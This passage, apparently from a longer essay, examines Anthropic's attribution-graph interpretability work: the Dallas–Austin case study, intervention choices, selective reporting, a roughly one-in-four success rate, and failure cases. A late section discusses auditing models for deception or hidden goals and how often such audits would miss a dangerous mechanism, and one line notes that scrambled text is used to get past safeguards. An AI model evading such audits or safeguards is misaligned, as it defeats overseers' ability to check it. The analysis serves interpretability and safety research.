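| capital | Four that activate most on the exact word "capital", and others that respond to the idea in several languages |
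| Texas | Several for different Texas subjects, such as the state's law and government |
| say a capital | One that promotes US state capitals, one that promotes national capitals more strongly, and one whose promoted words look unrelated but which often activates just before a national capital |
| say Austin | One that activates on landmarks in central Texas and promotes the word "Austin" |

In the resulting diagram, the Dallas features, with some help from features for the word "state", activate the Texas features. The word "capital" activates the "say a capital" group. The Texas and "say a capital" groups then raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" group. The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", bypassing the Texas features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku does reason in two steps here, but that a shortcut operates alongside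 them. They do not report how much each contributes to the answer.

The groupings are sensible for this prompt, but other researchers might have drawn them differently. A feature for Texas law belongs with the others only because they all relate to Texas, since law is irrelevant here. Ameisen and colleagues write that they may group features by the texts that activate them, the words they promote or their connections, depending on the analysis and the claim they want to make. In a graph of how the 18-layer model identifies basketball as Michael Jordan's sport, their Michael Jordan group includes a feature that activates more strongly on the word "synergy".

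One practical reason to group features is that the CLT often splits what a person would regard as one concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, so no single feature could represent "say 'during'" across them. But a group made for one prompt may not carry over to the next, where different features for the same concept may be active, which makes it hard to check how general a mechanism is.

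Labels can also be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds two-digit numbers, they could check each feature on all 10,000 possible sums, and they found many mistakes in the labels they had based on ordinary text. For instance, they had labelled one feature as representing a sum ending in 5, when it actually detects a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9. They cannot check features this completely in most subjects, and they expect labels there to be less reliable.

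Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically, for instance by clustering them on their connections, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. They left it to readers to judge whether the groups make sense. Others have since tried to automate this step, often starting with the Dallas prompt. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes several days of annotating that graph by hand before the search for a faster way. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a language model to write four or five variations of a prompt with the same structure but different content, so that researchers can group features by how they respond instead of by how similar they look. *ADAG* (2026) presents a fully automatic system that sorts features into 64 groups by their attributions and has a language model describe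 each group. It applies the system to a whole dataset of questions about capitals. A person still sets the number of groups, but it is the same for every prompt.

### Inhibiting Dallas and swapping Texas for California

The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers treat it as a source of hypotheses about Haiku. They test these hypotheses by intervening in Haiku itself. On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues set the features in one group at a time to −2 times their original values and recorded the effects on the other groups and the answer.

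Without any intervention, Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98 percent. When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features became much weaker, while the "say a capital" features hardly changed. The model's top answers became Albany, at 34 percent, and Sacramento, at 33 percent, as expected if it was still producing a state capital but had lost the information about which state. When the researchers inhibited the "say a capital" group instead, the model produced answers that were not capitals. One of the tests left "Austin" at 91 percent, so not every group in the diagram is essential to the answer.

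The researchers then tried to change the intermediate step. They made a graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found a group of California features where the Texas features had been. Back on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas group and activated the California group, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". They repeated the experiment with features from four other prompts, as reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*:

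| City in the other prompt | Features that replaced Texas | Strength | Haiku's top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

These results are the best evidence in the Dallas example. The prompt still mentions Dallas and never California, yet the model names California's capital rather than its largest city or the state itself. If Haiku had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, replacing the Texas features should not have had such a specific effect. In the last three cases, the replacement features had to be four times as strong as those for US states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for provinces, countries and empires fit less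 naturally into a mechanism that was handling a US state.

The experiments are less informative about the shortcut. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakens both the shortcut and the route through Texas. In the swap, the Dallas features remain active, but the researchers push the Texas features well below zero and add strong features for another place. These changes could overwhelm even a large shortcut. The tests show that changing the Texas step can determine the answer, but not how much Haiku normally depends on that step.

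### Choosing the strength and the layer

Ameisen and colleagues report that they often had to set features to negative values, rather than just switch them off, to change the model's answer noticeably. When they added a feature from another prompt, they often made it much stronger than it normally gets. They call their choice of strengths ad hoc and guided by what worked. In one example, the 18-layer model completes the acronym of the fictional National Digital Analytics Group. Setting the group of features that promotes A as the second letter to minus one times its original value had only a minor effect, but setting it to minus five times had a clear effect.

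The researchers suspect that they need such large changes because their features capture only part of each mechanism. If so, their size is a sign of how much the diagram leaves out. Still, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a wrongly labelled feature would be unlikely to produce such a specific effect.

The researchers also have to choose the last layer at which they change the model's MLP outputs. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so adding its full effect at each one could count the same influence twice. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues first run the model normally and record the output of every MLP layer. They then run it again, replacing each MLP output up to the chosen layer with the recorded value plus the change they want to make. After that layer, the model runs normally.

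If the chosen layer is too early, the intervention misses some of what the feature writes. If it is too late, the recorded values block the later steps through which the feature would have affected the answer. In the acronym example, features for the word "Analytics" work mainly through other features in layer 13 and beyond, so the effect of inhibiting them should level off before layer 13 and shrink towards the end. The researchers therefore had to choose a layer, and in their case studies they typically tried a range and used the one with the largest effect.

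Reporting only the largest effect across layers is a form of selection within a single experiment, because it shows what a group of features can do at the most favourable layer. A group with a large effect at every layer could have the same maximum as a group with a large effect at only one. Publishing the effect at every layer, as Ameisen and colleagues did for the "Analytics" features, would distinguish the two.

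Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments is also close to automatic. The edges come from the directions that one feature writes and another reads, so when attention is frozen in the experiment as well, inhibiting the first feature is almost certain to weaken the second as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues explain that effects further along are the real test. If A activates B, and B activates C, then A's effect on B is nearly guaranteed, but its effects on C and on the output could differ from the graph's predictions. In the Dallas example, the drop in the Texas features is therefore weaker evidence than the change of answer from Austin to Albany or Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues likewise regard effects on the model's output as the most important check.

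### What the diagrams leave out

The printed diagrams are much simpler than the pruned graphs. Lindsey and colleagues say that many of the features active on a prompt are usually "boring" because their role is obvious. On an addition problem, for example, many features represent only the fact that the prompt involves numbers, or make the model more likely to answer with a number. These features are necessary, but they do not explain how the model arrives at the right number, so the researchers often omit them.

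Ameisen and colleagues report average scores for how much of the computation their whole graphs capture. They chose not to score the simplified diagrams, reasoning that a diagram that leaves out the boring parts would be insufficient by design. They left it to future work to find a principled way to separate out the interesting parts and measure what is lost.

This is a reasonable explanation for a low score but a weaker reason not to report one, since it leaves readers as uncertain as the simplified circuits in *Zoom In* do. A researcher could keep the boring features as they are and measure how much of the model's preference for Austin over other capitals comes from the boxes. Researchers also have some freedom in what they omit, because they decide which features are boring after seeing the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their simplifications are subjective, and that even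 in their successful cases they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Safeguards against choosing too freely

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and supernodes before they measured the effects of interventions. Several hundred features can be grouped in many ways, so researchers who saw the results first could move features between groups until the diagram matched the experiment. Lindsey and colleagues also tried to settle on a case before running follow-up experiments, so that they would not include it just because the experiments happened to succeed. Neither rule covers the choice of intervention strength or layer.

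The researchers also published interactive versions of the graphs, in which readers can look up the features inside each box and the texts that activate them, to check, for example, whether a feature belongs in the Texas group. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs of smaller open models, including Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Users can choose their own prompts and run their own interventions on these models, but not on Haiku. The release also included graphs that Anthropic had not yet analysed.

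The researchers acknowledge that they did not preregister their hypotheses (record them before looking at the results) or compare their findings blind with what people would have guessed. Their subjective view is that the method revealed mechanisms they would not have thought of. In at least one case, the results did contradict their expectations. When they studied how Haiku finishes a rhyming couplet with the word "rabbit", they expected the model to improvise the rhyme at the end of the line, but they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the line began.

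None of these precautions affects which prompts appear in the paper. Lindsey and colleagues say they present successes, taken from the roughly one in four prompts on which the graphs gave them satisfying insight. They call the cases "existence proofs" that particular mechanisms operate in particular contexts, and "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools. They suspect similar mechanisms occur elsewhere but say they cannot guarantee it.

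This bias is hard to avoid because analysing graphs takes so long. By their account, a trained researcher can sometimes spot the key mechanism in a graph in under ten minutes, but usually needs one or two hours to understand the overall picture, and longer to test it. At two hours each, a random sample of 100 prompts would take one person about five working weeks before any experiments. Lindsey and colleagues defend studying selected cases in depth by comparing their method to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries it makes possible. This is a good argument for publishing the Dallas example. But they also write that Haiku "routinely" uses several reasoning steps internally to decide what to say, and the Dallas prompt cannot show how often that happens.

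## The labs' own estimates of how often the method works

Anthropic's papers of March 2025 contain one estimate of how often attribution graphs work. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that, "though it's difficult to quantify precisely," the graphs had given them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Casper had objected that Olah and colleagues picked three circuits without accounting for all the others they could have examined. A success rate partly answers that objection, but how fully depends on details that Lindsey and colleagues left out.

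The labs do not say how many prompts they tried or how they chose them. Even if they had chosen the prompts at random, the precision of their estimates would depend on how many they tried. With 10 successes in 40 random prompts, the true success rate would probably lie between 14 and 40 percent, and with 100 successes in 400, between 21 and 29 percent.

They also do not define satisfying insight or mention a second person who judged the same graphs. In the BERT study, annotators found patterns in most of the random directions they looked at, so one researcher's sense of understanding is weak evidence. It is also unclear whether an explanation had to hold up under an intervention to count. A strict grader might have counted one of the published case studies as a failure. In it, Haiku completes the French for 'The opposite of "small" is' with "grand", and the graph shows features for smallness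 leading to features for largeness. But the features for opposites seem to act by changing where the model's attention goes, which the method could not trace. Lindsey and colleagues present the case as a success, though they also call this gap a kind of "counterexample" to their approach.

Ameisen and colleagues give a better-defined figure, with an explicit rule for choosing examples, for how often a replacement model's top prediction for the next word matches the original model's. They replaced the MLP layers of their 18-layer research model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, without the corrections that force a match on a single prompt, and the two models agreed 50 percent of the time. They sampled the prompts at random from an open dataset and kept only words that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. This rule, which readers may dislike,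 was meant to exclude uninteresting cases. The figure does not measure understanding, since a replacement model can predict the right word without anyone being able to explain how.

### Which way the quarter could mislead

If the researchers mostly tried promising prompts, their estimate that the method works a quarter of the time would be too high for ordinary text. They had good reason to choose such prompts, because a graph can take hours to analyse and they knew what their method was bad at. The prompts in the two papers are mostly short, and many have a single clear answer.

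The estimated success rate would be too low if the researchers looked for difficult cases. They had reason to, because a team developing a tool learns more from trying to break it than from repeating what works. They did so at least some of the time, since their published failures include a request in scrambled text, which few users would ever send.

The mix of prompts can greatly affect the success rate. Suppose graphs work on half of all short factual prompts and a tenth of all others. A team that tries three short factual prompts for every five others will succeed on 25 percent of its prompts. If only one in twenty prompts in ordinary use is short and factual, the same method would succeed on 12 percent of prompts there.

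It is also unclear what counts as one attempt. A researcher whose first graph is muddled may reword the prompt and try again. If only the fourth wording gives a clear graph, the success rate is 25% when counted by prompt but 100% when counted by behaviour.

A few weeks after the papers appeared, Joshua Batson, who leads Anthropic's work on circuits and is one of Lindsey's co-authors, gave a second estimate in a lecture at Stanford. A listener asked how carefully the team had selected its examples and whether the method works for most sentences. Batson replied that "you learn something about most things you try", then said that the team could see some non-trivial part of the mechanism on about 40 percent of prompts. This can be consistent with the earlier estimate of a quarter, because seeing part of a mechanism is a lower bar than gaining satisfying insight. The share rises from a quarter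 to 40 percent to "most" as the wording gets looser, and neither source gives a count to support any of these figures.

Batson added that starting a graph takes about 60 seconds of a researcher's time. Researchers can therefore tolerate a low success rate when exploring, and they can easily run many prompts and keep the best.

Another listener asked whether a graph that looked compelling had ever failed when the team intervened in the model. Batson said that the best ones had held up, apart from some small failures described in the papers, and that the team had "maybe been lucky". If the best graphs do generally hold up, requiring a successful intervention would exclude few of them, but Batson did not say how the weaker ones fared.

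### Planned rhymes in about half of the poems

The couplet that ends in "rabbit" raises a similar problem. Lindsey and colleagues took the early "rabbit" and "habit" features as evidence that Haiku plans its rhymes. In a side note, they report finding features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. Again, they do not say how many poems they investigated or how they chose them.

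They offer two possible reasons for the other half. The transcoder may have no features for the planned words in those poems, or the model may not always plan. Only the first would be a failure of the method. If Haiku plans in a share P of poems and the method detects that planning with probability D, the researchers will find planning in a share P × D, assuming no false detections. A result of one half is equally consistent with a model that always plans and a method that misses half the cases (1 × 0.5), a model that plans half the time and a method that misses nothing (0.5 × 1), or anything in between.

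Lindsey and colleagues ran one further test on a random sample of 25 poems. They injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the end of the first line, and in 70 percent of cases Haiku ended the next line with the injected word. Given a line about moonlight, for example, it produced one about a meadow's "verdant green". The sample is small but much better selected than the main example. But the test measures how often Haiku follows a plan that researchers have supplied, so it cannot settle how often Haiku makes one by itself. The scoring may also have been generous, because one line printed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare".

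### Why graphs fail

Ameisen and colleagues published several failures in detail. Two of them happened because the method freezes attention, so a graph cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another, which is sometimes all that researchers want to know.

The simpler failure occurs on a passage about visiting Aunt Sally, in which the next sentence breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". In this behavior, which researchers call induction, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. The graph has an edge from "Sally" features on the earlier name to the answer "Sally", which shows that the model copied the name but not how it selected which word to copy. Earlier researchers had already worked out how induction happens in a model with only two layers, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen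 as a step backwards on this prompt.

In the second case, Haiku is asked which year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and correctly answers B. The graph attributes this mainly to a feature that activates on the words following a letter B in brackets, and doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. The researchers investigated further by hand and found three features that seem to activate on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were important, but the researchers could only conjecture how the model used them.

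Ameisen and colleagues write that their graphs were "essentially useless" in many cases because they left out attention. They say attention was not central to the paper's case studies, so the method's limits shaped which examples readers saw.

A third failure comes from error nodes. The researchers gave Haiku a request, written in scrambled text, for harmful software, and it refused. In the graph, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. Features connected with refusal appear further on, but nobody can trace what activated them. Ameisen and colleagues do not find this surprising, because the text is so unlike the transcoder's usual input. It is still a problem for safety work, since people trying to get past a model's safeguards often write in unusual ways.

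Graphs can also fail because they show only active features by default. When someone asks Haiku about a person it has never heard of, features for being unable to answer become active. Features for familiar people normally suppress them. To explain why the model wrongly answers a question, a researcher may therefore need to know why the features for being unable to answer were inactive. The team found these features by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with the same question about an invented Michael Batkin. Such comparisons work well when the researcher already suspects what is missing, but otherwise there is no obvious place to start among tens of millions of inactive features.

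### Explaining attention

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to the first two failures. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which chooses separately where to look. For a given head, the score for looking from one word (the query) to another (the key) is

s = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q and x_k are the model's internal activity on the two words and W is a matrix of weights belonging to that head. Kamath and colleagues used SAEs to rewrite the activity on each word as a sum of features, which turns the score into

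s = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ) + terms for the SAEs' constants and errors

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i on the query word, gⱼ is the strength of feature j on the key word, and dᵢ and dⱼ are their directions. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. If their strengths are 3 and 2 and the head's weights match their directions with a value of 0.5, the pair adds 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown a QK attribution, after "query" and "key". They also compute how much of each edge in the graph passes through each head, so researchers know which heads to examine.

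They found that the model repeats the name in "Aunt Sally" in two stages. At "Sally", features for first names direct attention back to the title before it, and the model marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. When "Aunt" appears again, another set of heads attends to names, especially those of aunts and uncles, and so to "Sally". To test this, the researchers turned down the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally", but only in their effect on where those heads attend. Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The researchers had to do this in roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, perhaps because other heads take over when one stops. They left open how the model would choose between several aunts in the same text.

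On the World War II question, the heads that carry the answer attend to words with an active "correct answer" feature, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the feature on option B and adding it to one of the wrong options, and report that the experiments supported their account. The new method got one step further, but error nodes then kept them from tracing how the model decides that 1945 is correct, as had happened with the scrambled request.

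The attention work also examined how Haiku correctly answers "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads respond when the object and the stated colour fit, and others when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer to "no". The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the colour of a banana and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this. The result counts somewhat against the suspicion that researchers only find the mechanisms they look for.

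The success rate is not necessarily above a quarter now, because the new graphs do more than add detail to the old ones. To keep track of the heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder with SAEs at every layer, so the influences that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear. They warn that some of these influences may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt being studied. Nobody has published what share of the original failures came from attention, and they do not report what share of those the new method resolves. If both shares were half, the rate would rise from 25 to about 44 percent. Kamath and colleagues call their case studies "first attempts" and do not report how many prompts they tried.

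### The search for a newer figure

The best opportunity for an update came in August 2025, when researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode published a joint review of circuit research. Lin (2025) announced the review in *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!*, along with new features for Neuronpedia, a public website where anyone can make attribution graphs of small open models. According to the review, by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, the site's users had made more than 7,000 graphs by then. Several groups had also rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, turned out to use both a Texas step and a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, much as Haiku does.

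The review does not estimate how many of the 7,000 graphs explained anything. It describes them qualitatively, as generally sensible but with some parts missing or uninterpretable, and reports that in many cases error nodes are "simply too prevalent" to trace the important circuits. The reviewers do score the completeness of graphs on 260 curated prompts for GPT-2, by measuring how much of the influence on the output comes from the prompt and how much from error nodes. But a graph can score well on this and still be too tangled for anyone to understand. For future work, they propose measuring how long researchers take to get from noticing a behaviour to explaining it correctly. This measure would require an explanation to be correct, not just "satisfying".

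Anthropic does not seem to have published a newer success rate since, and none seems to have appeared for the production models of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The system cards that companies publish with new models do not seem to include one either. One quarter therefore remains the standard figure, although it describes a small production model released in October 2024 and a version of the method that its developers have since changed. It could be too high or too low for current models, and there is no published evidence to correct it with.

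### Candour or a warning sign

Anthropic's estimate that its method works about a quarter of the time can be read as unusually candid. Researchers rarely report how often their method fails, and Anthropic's team volunteered the number. The team also published the failed graphs, explained what went wrong and began working on fixes. Critics of the case studies now rely on the estimate, and without it they would have had only a suspicion.

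One can also read the one-in-four success rate as confirmation that the published examples are the best of many attempts. Lindsey and colleagues describe ten investigations, which at that rate would take about forty attempts, and more if some successes went unpublished. The paper discloses this near the beginning, but Anthropic's shorter public summary could leave a different impression. The summary describes the examples as "simple tasks representative of ten crucial model behaviors", while the paper calls them a biased sample. The summary presumably means that each task illustrates a behaviour, and it does say that the method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

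Both readings are correct but incomplete, and the success rate helps show how serious the selection is. If one meaningless graph in twenty looks convincing, forty attempts would produce about two false successes, too few to account for all ten successes. A thousand attempts would produce about fifty, which is more than enough. Selection at a rate of one in four is therefore a poor explanation for the published mechanisms, especially where interventions also changed the model's answer in the predicted way. But the selection matters a great deal for anyone who assumes that the next prompt will give as clear a result as the Dallas one.

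### What an audit would miss

Failures matter more when the method is used for safety than in a collection of case studies. Lindsey and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually inspect models for deception or hidden goals, but they warn against overstating how ready their method is. They write that they might "get lucky" and catch a problem, as they did in some of their examples, but the method would very likely miss important computation. If a company used it in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy), finding no problems would justify only a "very modest update" against the idea that the model is dangerous.

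Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and uses a method that would detect it a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 16 percent. With a method that detects 95 percent of such mechanisms, it would fall to about 1 percent.

The one-in-four figure is only a stand-in for the detection rate, because nobody knows whether dangerous mechanisms are easier or harder to see than the ones in the case studies. If auditors examined ten prompts, and each gave an independent one-in-four chance of detection, they would miss the problem only 6 percent of the time. But the published failures have systematic causes. If a dangerous mechanism works mainly through attention, or if the transcoder has no features for it, the method may miss it on all ten prompts for the same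 reason.

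## Random samples of features and prompts

Readers cannot check the one-in-four estimate because Anthropic has not published the prompts behind it. But the company has also tested its methods on randomly chosen features and prompts, and it reports the sample size for most of these tests. Unlike hand-picked examples, random samples can support claims about how common a result is.

### Random features against random neurons

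Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, and researchers can study a model's neurons without one, so Templeton and colleagues compared features with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. They inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand and found the neurons significantly less interpretable, because they typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

The researchers then automatically scored 100 random features and 100 random neurons, using a method from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), their team's study of a one-layer model. Claude 3 Opus reads passages in which a feature is active, writes a description of the feature, and uses that description to predict how active the feature will be on new passages. The closer the predictions are to the real activity, the higher the automated interpretability score. On average, the random features scored significantly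 higher than the random neurons. They also scored higher on the 0-to-3 specificity scale that the team had used for the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

A random sample of 100 features is almost as precise for this dictionary, which has 12 million live features, as it would be for one with ten thousand. If 60 of the 100 were clear, the share in the whole dictionary would probably lie between 50 and 69 percent. A bigger problem than the sample size is that Templeton and colleagues set no score above which a feature counts as interpretable. Earlier in the paper, they had put off "strong claims (such as most features being interpretable)" until this comparison. The comparison shows that features are clearer than neurons, which is a low bar, but it doesn't show whether most features are clear.

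A random sample of features also gives each feature equal weight, however often it is active. Suppose a dictionary has 900 clear features, each active on one token in a thousand, and 100 confusing ones, each active on one token in ten. Nine tenths of the features are clear, but about one clear feature and ten confusing ones are active on an average token. This example is extreme, but the problem has occurred in practice. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), one way of training SAEs produced many uninterpretable features that were active very often, until the team changed its training procedure.

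Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the SAE's features merely duplicated individual neurons. For a random subset of features in the smallest SAE, they searched all earlier layers for the neuron whose activity correlated most strongly with the feature's. For 82 percent of the features, the best match had a correlation of 0.3 or less. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Aizi objected that 0.3 is far above chance, since the best match in a simulation with random data was below 0.02. They can both be right. The SAE's input includes the output of those earlier neurons, so some correlation is expected, but a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 percent of a feature's variation.

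Average scores are hard to judge without seeing the features themselves. Bricken and colleagues put the features of their one-layer model online for anyone to browse. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues published 50 random transcoder features from various layers of both their 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They don't report how many of the 50 are clear, but readers can count for themselves.

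### Dead features and missing boroughs

A dictionary's stated size can be misleading because some of its features may be dead. In Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs, larger dictionaries had a higher share of dead features, meaning those that stayed inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the SAE | Share that were dead | Live features (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
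| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

The largest SAE has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. Some of the dead features may just be rare, since a feature that activates once in 100 million tokens on average has about a 90 percent chance of never activating in the sample. The researchers expected better training to reduce the number of dead features.

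The live features also leave part of the model's activity unexplained. Each SAE accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the layer it reconstructed, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token.

Templeton and colleagues checked whole families of concepts to find out which were missing. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. An explanation that described mid-20th century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, but one that said "especially" Feynman would just pass.

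By this test, the largest SAE had features for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs. Sonnet can list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, so it can recall information about places that have no dedicated feature in the SAE.

Templeton and colleagues examined chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and found that larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had features for rarer concepts. An SAE with N live features became more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency in the training data reached slightly less than 1/N. For the largest SAE, this is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live features. The researchers thought it likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature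 in Sonnet, and they expected that finding them all with current methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had.

Information about a concept can be present even when the concept has no feature of its own, because several broad features can identify it together. In the researchers' example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City. An engineer who wanted to monitor such a concept would still have trouble, since no single feature would signal it.

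Coverage tests come close to the "called-shot" features Aizi had asked for. The team could not choose which places counted as London boroughs, and it reported its misses. But it did choose which families of concepts to test, and place names are much easier to list and check than forms of deception. For safety-related concepts, the only published count seems to be Aizi's own comparison of the lists for the smallest and largest SAEs, in which 7 of 22 features recurred. Biological weapons, for instance, appeared in both lists, while phishing and uranium enrichment appeared only in the smallest SAE's list.

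A commenter objected that the lists were not exhaustive. Aizi found this plausible but wondered how the team had found its features, because some pairs matched too neatly to have come from random checking. That makes the count even less like a random sample, so 7 in 22 is not a usable estimate of how often features recur. Larger SAEs also split features, so someone comparing two lists of names could easily overlook a match. For example, one San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

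### The sort and contrastive tests

Ameisen and colleagues scored their transcoder features with two tests that Anthropic introduced in 2024. In one, the sort test, a language model is given the texts that most strongly activate each of two features, then predicts which feature another text is more likely to activate.

The contrastive test starts from a list of concepts that includes photosynthesis, sarcasm and a beached whale. For each concept, a language model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves the concept. The researchers look for features that activate on only one of the two sentences. A model that has seen examples of what activates the feature then guesses which sentence activated it. Anthropic designed this test because a feature that seemed to represent flowers would sometimes activate on a description of one flower but not another.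 When this happens, either the feature or its label is imprecise.

Larger transcoders did better on both tests. Cross-layer transcoders did better than ordinary ones trained on each layer separately, and both did much better than neurons, even after the researchers set the neurons' weaker activations to zero.

These averages do not directly show what share of features are clear. Each test offers two answers, so guessing gives 50 percent. A score of 75 percent could mean that the model answers correctly three times out of four on every feature, or that it always answers correctly on half of them and guesses on the rest.

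Anthropic's team chose its tests by trying a large number of possible measures and keeping those that improved as the SAEs' training loss fell, since earlier experiments had convinced the team that a lower loss meant better features. This is a sensible way to discard noisy measures, but the measures it selects are likely to favour larger dictionaries, which usually have a lower loss. The team also kept a version of the sort test that uses random pairs of features. These pairs are usually about quite different subjects, and a model can tell a photosynthesis feature from a Python feature without identifying exactly what either represents.

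Anthropic warned that the tests measure only one notion of interpretability, and asked readers to treat the results like preliminary findings that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Templeton and colleagues had described the underlying difficulty: researchers train SAEs to be accurate and sparse as a stand-in for being interpretable, and there is no known set of true features to compare the results with.

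### How much of a graph the features account for

An attribution graph could explain little even if every feature were clear, because error nodes might carry most of the influence. Ameisen and colleagues measured this on 260 prompts, made by sampling random but nontrivial words from the Pile, a public collection of text. They published a random selection of the prompts with their graphs. One is from a patent and ends with "the optical fiber 104 is optically", where the next word is "coupled". Another is dialogue that ends with "Goodbye. Good", followed by "luck". These prompts are much closer to ordinary text than the Dallas prompt, and nobody picked the graphs for being easy to read.

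The main measure, the replacement score, is the share of the total influence on the output that comes from the prompt's words. The rest comes from error nodes, because every path traced back from the output ends at either a word of the prompt or an error node. The researchers calculate the score from the matrix B, which they also use for pruning. Each entry in B is the combined strength of all paths from one node to another.

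Suppose a graph has one input word, one feature and one output. The output takes 0.6 of its influence from the feature and 0.4 from an error node. The feature takes 0.7 from the input word and 0.3 from another error node. There is no direct edge from the input to the output, so the only path between them runs through the feature:

Influence of the input = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

Influence of the errors = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58

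The replacement score is therefore 0.42, although more than half of each node's input comes from sources other than errors. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages the non-error share of each node's input, giving influential nodes more weight. Here the shares are 0.6 for the output and 0.7 for the feature, with weights of 1 and 0.6, so the completeness score is (0.6 + 0.42) / 1.6, or about 0.64.

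The difference between the two scores grows with the length of the chain. If every node receives 80 percent of its input from non-error sources, completeness stays at 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four. Cross-layer transcoders do well partly because each feature can write to many layers at once, which shortens the chain. On an analogy between capitals, the average path was 2.3 steps long with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones.

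Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for one graph, based on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" (telephone). With ordinary transcoders, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37. These figures illustrate the method on a single prompt, which the team appears to have used during development. The researchers plot the averages for the 260 sampled prompts separately.

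The scores also apply to the full graph, whereas researchers read a pruned one. On the prompt about the made-up International Advanced Security Group, the completeness score fell from 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes to 0.70 for the default graph, with 55 nodes, and 0.58 for one with 27 nodes.

A graph can also score well while leaving out the main point. The method freezes attention, so an edge that carries a word from earlier in the prompt counts as explained even if nobody knows why the model attended to that word. For example, the "Aunt Sally" graph could score well without explaining how Haiku found the name.

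Outside researchers have since trained cross-layer transcoders on small open models. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Their transcoders explained about 70 to 80 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs, so they seem to copy their models less accurately than Anthropic's transcoder copied its 18-layer model. Scores can evidently differ a lot between models and prompts, so ranking methods by comparing scores across papers would be a mistake. Draye and colleagues also tried training a transcoder to maximise the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy.

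### Running the replacement model without corrections

A stricter test is to run the replacement model on its own and check whether it predicts the same next word as the original. An error at any layer can change the prediction. Ameisen and colleagues report 50 percent agreement on this test.

The local replacement model cannot serve for this test, because its error corrections guarantee a match.

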